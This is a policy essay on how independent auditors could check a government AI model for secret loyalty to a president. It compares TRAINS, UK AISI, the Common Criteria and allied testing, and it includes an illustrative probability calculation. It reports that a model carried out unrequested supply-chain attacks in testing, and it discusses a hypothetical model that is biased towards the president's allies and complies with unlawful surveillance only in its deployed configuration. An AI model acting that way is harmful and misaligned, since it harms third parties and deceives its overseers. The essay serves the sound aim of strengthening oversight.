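The United States already has an interagency group for testing AI, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI's predecessor set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants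 from more than ten agencies.

TRAINS members lend expertise and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement that the Commerce Department later took down, states that evaluators from across government "may participate" in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with reduced or removed safeguards. The announcement describes the resulting changes to companies' products as voluntary.

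| | Nuclear stockpile assessment | TRAINS, as NIST describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Statute | Created by the testing centre |
| Findings | Four separate letters, plus a summary | Joint assessments and feedback |
| Duty to challenge | Compulsory red teams | None mentioned |
| Route to Congress | Compulsory, with dates | None mentioned |
| Power to stop deployment | None | None mentioned |

Joint work suits the purpose of TRAINS, which is to pool scarce knowledge. A biologist at the National Institutes of Health and a codebreaker at the NSA will notice different dangers in the same model. But under NIST's description, a member who found favouritism towards the president's allies would have no right to a separate written finding and no way to send it to Congress. She could raise it with the group, but its chair works for the commerce secretary.

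Congress could build the separate-letter procedure on TRAINS, because its members already have specialists and several have experience with secret work. Congress would have to name the agencies that must each write a letter and give each one its own access to the model, since the companies currently sign their agreements with CAISI.

### An invented calculation on shared pressure

Suppose the security ministry needs three signatures to deploy its model, and all three signers have found the favouritism. The president's staff press each of them to approve it anyway. If each signer has an illustrative 50 per cent chance of yielding and decides independently, the chance that all three yield is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent.

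Suppose there is also a 40 per cent chance that a single order makes all three yield, such as a threat to dismiss anyone who refuses. In the other 60 per cent of cases, they decide independently as before. The chance that all three yield is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125, or 47.5 per cent. Adding signers reduces only the second term, so the total cannot fall below 40 per cent.

More signers also make mistaken refusals more likely. If each of three signers independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a sound model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent.

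| Signers | All yield, deciding independently | All yield, with a 40% chance of one order moving everyone | Someone wrongly blocks a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 41.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40.1% | 40.1% |

Increasing the number of signers from three to ten barely reduces the risk from a loyal model but nearly triples the risk of blocking a good one. Reducing the chance of a common order to all signers is far more effective. If that chance fell from 40 to 10 per cent, three signers would all yield 21 per cent of the time, about half as often as ten signers would at the original 40 per cent.

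A legislature worried about obstruction might require two objections to block a model. Wrongful blocks would fall to 0.7 per cent, but the loyal model would get through whenever at least two of the three signers yielded. With the common order included, that would happen 70 per cent of the time, the same as with a single signer.

Letters that cannot block deployment avoid much of this trade-off. Ten agencies could each write one, and a mistaken letter would cause an argument rather than a delay. The ministry could deploy the model despite the letters, but the legislature would know what the agencies had found.

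The real risk could be higher than these figures, since the signers might all rely on the same test and miss the favouritism. The president could also replace people who refuse. If he could replace each of the three once, and each replacement were also as likely to yield as not, he would get all three signatures 42 per cent of the time instead of 12.5 per cent, assuming each person decides independently.

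### One president, several signers

A president can dismiss the heads of three executive agencies on the same evening, as Trump did with more than a dozen inspectors general, so the three are only formally separate signers. *Slaughter* makes such dismissals hard to prevent by statute, particularly if the agency heads can block a deployment by refusing to sign.

The nuclear laboratories are somewhat better protected because companies run them. Triad National Security, for example, operates Los Alamos under a contract with NNSA, so the president cannot simply dismiss the laboratory's director as he could a cabinet secretary. But the Energy Department can pressure the company through the contract, and it funds all three laboratories. Trump's November 2026 instruction that contractors tell the White House about congressional requests may also apply to the laboratories.

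Congress has also barred anyone, including senior officials of the two departments and the White House budget office, from punishing or constraining a laboratory director who gives the president or Congress a professional view of the stockpile. The provision, the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, also covers the commander, as a member of the Nuclear Weapons Council. AI auditors have no equivalent protection, and this one is a good model. However, it provides no penalty or remedy of its own, and a president who relieved the commander could give another reason. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Charles Brown, without giving a reason.

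Signers are independent to the extent that a president has to win over each of them separately. They need different employers, different funding and their own copies of the evidence, so that one dismissal, budget cut or secrecy ruling cannot stop them all. It also helps if they can return to careers that do not depend on the president, as a laboratory scientist might. A president gains less by dismissing signers if they have already deposited their results outside their agencies.

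At least one signer should work outside the executive. An auditor who answers to Congress could write one of the three letters, though giving her a veto would probably be unconstitutional under *Bowsher*. The president could not dismiss her or testers from an allied government, but he could cite secrecy to deny either of them access to the model.

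## The UK AI Security Institute and sign-off by allies

An American president can dismiss or overrule auditors in his own executive branch, but he cannot dismiss one who works for another government. UK AISI is the obvious foreign candidate, because it has tested American models before their release since 2024 and has several times the budget and staff of its American counterpart. If the security ministry also needed a British signature to deploy its model, the president could no longer secure every signature with a single order. But he would still control what the British testers saw. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

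### A research unit without a statute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute in November 2023 to test new models before and after their release, according to the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Parliament has never given it legal powers. It relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, so a company can refuse it access to a model without breaking any rule.

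In July 2026 the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed the institute on his first day in office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. The move brought Britain's auditors closer to the head of government about three months before the press reported a similar American plan.

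The institute's directors are Henry de Zoete, who once advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, its vice-chair since September, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has about 200 staff, according to its advertisement for a director, and has reported funding of £66 million a year. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, gives no separate figure for the institute.

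### Tests of American models

In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes share research and test models together. Later that year, before the release of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both institutes tested the models separately and compared results. In one American test, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. Having two sets of results makes it harder for one government to soften a finding unnoticed, but neither institute examined whose interests the models served.

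UK AISI has also tested American models on its own. In April 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries then asked to learn from the institute's work. The hardest part of the evaluation was the 32-step attack on a simulated network that Kimi K3 later attempted. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

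The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. Nobody had asked it to, and the victims were outside its assigned task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. This test is closer to a loyalty test than the network attack is, because it measured what a model does without being told to, but a test for secret loyalty would also have to determine who benefits from the model's actions.

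UK AISI published the Astra results on 28 September, more than three months after White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing and four days after news broke of the White House's request to the two companies. British testers could therefore still embarrass an American company at a time when their American colleagues might not have been able to. But OpenAI had begun to release Astra 25 days before the results were published, and it had no obligation to wait for them.

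### The White House asks for the models first

The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

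Anthropic had already declined to share its Mythos 5.1 model, explaining that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. After June's export controls, the company had reason to expect that refusing the request would lead to an order.

The stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. This is sensible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws will find them in American software too.

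After weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident the testing would continue, but said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

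The talks restored access but showed that it depends on good relations between the two governments. If British testers found that an American model favoured the president's allies, their minister would have to consider whether publishing the finding would stop the institute from getting access to the next model.

### What a British signature would require

UK AISI mostly receives models from the companies that make them. The supplier's copy of the security ministry's model might contain the secret preference for the president's allies, but it lacks the minister's standing instruction. If British testers gave that copy the same 100 unlawful surveillance requests, it might refuse 97, and they would truthfully report a good result even though the ministry's version complies with 96. To detect this, they would need the model as the ministry runs it, with its instructions, filters and any extra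 training. Their approval should cover only that exact package, identified by a digital fingerprint, so that it lapses when the ministry changes anything.

The institute's testers would also need permission to see American secrets. Britain and the United States share more intelligence than almost any other two countries, but American officials can close a document to all foreigners, and the ministry could do this with the minister's instruction. If it gave the testers access, the usual terms would forbid them to pass on what they learned without American consent. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, a civil servant who makes a damaging disclosure of another state's confidential information commits a crime. So a tester with clearance could find the 290 unfavourable rankings in 400 pairs but not be free to tell anyone without that consent.

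The two governments could deal with this by agreeing in advance what the testers may publish. On a fixed date, the testers might release one line giving the package's fingerprint and a result of "approved", "refused" or "not examined". An adversary would learn almost nothing from it. A legislator who saw "refused" could ask for the reasons in a closed session. A president could withdraw from the agreement, but would have to do so before that date and explain why.

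A refusal to sign off would bind the ministry only if American law said so. Congress probably could not give a British official a veto, because after *Slaughter* it would be hard to defend giving executive power to someone no American can remove. A 60-day spending freeze, like the one suggested for GAO audits, is more promising. It could start when Congress received the testers' verdict, and the verdict could have a deadline so that the testers could not block the model by working slowly. If the ministry had denied access, a verdict of "not examined" would have to keep the money frozen, since otherwise the ministry would gain by denying it. The GAO could decide which side was to blame for a missing examination.

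### Security certificates that cross borders

Governments already rely on one another's security tests for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards, using an international standard called the Common Criteria. The manufacturer lists the security functions of a particular version, a licensed laboratory tests that version against the list, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Five countries started the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement in 1998, and about 30 have now joined. Members accept one another's certificates without repeating the tests, and they inspect one another's certification bodies. Britain closed its own certification scheme in 2019 but still accepts foreign certificates.

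A certificate matters most where a buyer's rules require one. American policy requires commercial security products to be evaluated before agencies use them in national security systems, and the NSA runs the programme that oversees these evaluations.

The arrangement's limits would exclude the security ministry's model. Members don't have to accept a certificate unless it follows jointly agreed requirements or uses one of the two lowest of seven levels of scrutiny. They may also reject a foreign certificate when the product will protect classified information, so each government keeps control of decisions about its most sensitive systems.

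| What sign-off needs | UK AISI's tests of American models | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The version in use | Usually the company's version, before release | One exact version and configuration |
| Access to secrets | Whatever the company agrees to share | The manufacturer's design documents; members can exempt classified uses |
| A public refusal | Published results, but no pass or fail | Published certificates; a product that fails just gets none |
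| A legal consequence | None | Some buyers' rules require a certificate |

Another weakness is that the laboratory checks only the manufacturer's claims. If the ministry wrote the claims for its model and left out loyalty, an honest laboratory could certify the model without testing its loyalty. An arrangement for AI would need to have a compulsory list of questions, as the nuclear laboratories do, and to publish refusals.

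### Why an ally might not help

Many Americans would object to any foreign role. Voters can punish a president for a bad surveillance system, but they can't hold British officials accountable, and an allied government might dislike the president's lawful policies. The objection is strong against a British veto but weaker against a published verdict that Congress is free to ignore.

The ministry would also worry about spying, with some reason. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, British intelligence hacked Belgacom, a telecommunications company in allied Belgium. UK AISI has close links to British intelligence, since an earlier interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The ministry could reduce the risk by having the testers work in an American building, use invented tips that name no real informant, and take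 home only the scores.

Britain's dependence on the United States is harder to get round. Britain has no major AI developer of its own. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), the technology secretary of the time warned that five American companies control 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI. Britain also relies on American intelligence and on missiles from a shared stockpile for its nuclear deterrent. An American president could use any of these dependencies to put pressure on Britain. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia.

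A president can also punish foreign officials personally. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Similar sanctions could cut off a British tester's access to American banks, software and conferences, even if she kept her job.

Allies do sometimes refuse to cooperate, though. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, denied the report. If the report was right, Britain withheld the intelligence without announcing it, and a published refusal to approve the president's AI would be a much more open challenge.

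The ally might also have its own reasons to hide a finding. Its intelligence service could exploit a model with a secret bias, or its prime minister could use the finding privately as leverage in trade talks. If each country tested the other's systems, the two leaders could agree to approve each other's. Congress could make such a bargain harder by listing several acceptable allies in law and having one chosen at random for each test, so the president would not know in advance which government to approach.

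### Who controls the auditors in London

British testers would be independent of an American president but not of their own prime minister, whose government has most of the same powers over them that a president has over American testers. The institute is part of the Cabinet Office, and ministers set its remit. When Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, the government announced that she would report directly to him and the technology secretary in that role.

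British civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes, and ministers cannot dismiss them as freely as an American president can dismiss political appointees. But in September 2022 Liz Truss's government forced out Tom Scholar, the Treasury's most senior official, within days of taking office.

A minister has already used the power to set the standard in a way that could affect whether the institute tests models for loyalty. The institute's original tasks included social harms such as bias. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. He said its work would not change, and he may only have meant that it should concentrate on weapons, hacking and crime. But comparing how a model treats a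 leader's allies and critics is a test for bias, and a cautious director could cite his announcement as a reason not to run it.

On 30 November, Burnham asked the institute to publish a letter to him which said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter supported his campaign for an international agreement, so his request is weak evidence of what he would do with a finding against his own government.

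For years, politicians have proposed giving the AI Security Institute a statutory basis. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, and the government later told a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports of a plan to make the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, which would separate it from day-to-day ministerial control. In July 2025, asked about statutory powers for the institute, a minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them. In October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, complained that the government's latest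 plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

In November the Commons business and science committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. The committee wants a separate regulator that can pause training, prohibit deployment and require independent checks, while the institute supplies technical evidence. This would let the institute's scientists report a fault without also deciding whether to ban the product. However, the proposals are mainly about companies, and a regulator for developers might not examine a model that a ministry had altered for its own use.

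Parliament could protect such a regulator more firmly than Congress can, because British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament as *Slaughter* struck down removal protection. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, can be removed only if both Houses ask the monarch. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent economic forecasts, offered Truss's government a forecast in September 2022, but the government announced large tax cuts without asking for one. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that lets the office produce its assessment even when the Treasury does not ask. An AI law could likewise let auditors test and report on a ministry's model without an invitation. A government with a large majority could repeal the law, though it would have to do so in public.

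### The international network

A group of countries would be harder to intimidate than Britain alone. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

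Its members compare methods and run joint tests. In the first test, they evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could change the results. That would matter for sign-off because a government could blame an unwelcome finding on how an ally worded its questions. This excuse would be less convincing if the members agreed on a method for comparing 400 pairs before anyone saw a result.

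The network cannot withhold approval of anything. It has no treaty and no right to demand a model, and no member country's law makes a deployment wait for its opinion. The United States is also a member, so if the network needed unanimous agreement, it could not publish a finding against an American president without his officials' consent.

Burnham wants to go further when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His proposed "Manchester Compact" would let independent experts check how AI developers manage risks, and UK AISI is to publish draft international standards. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain could start with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, which ministers have named as partners. They could test openly available models together and publish separate results without American permission, but they would still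 need the security ministry to give them access to its model.
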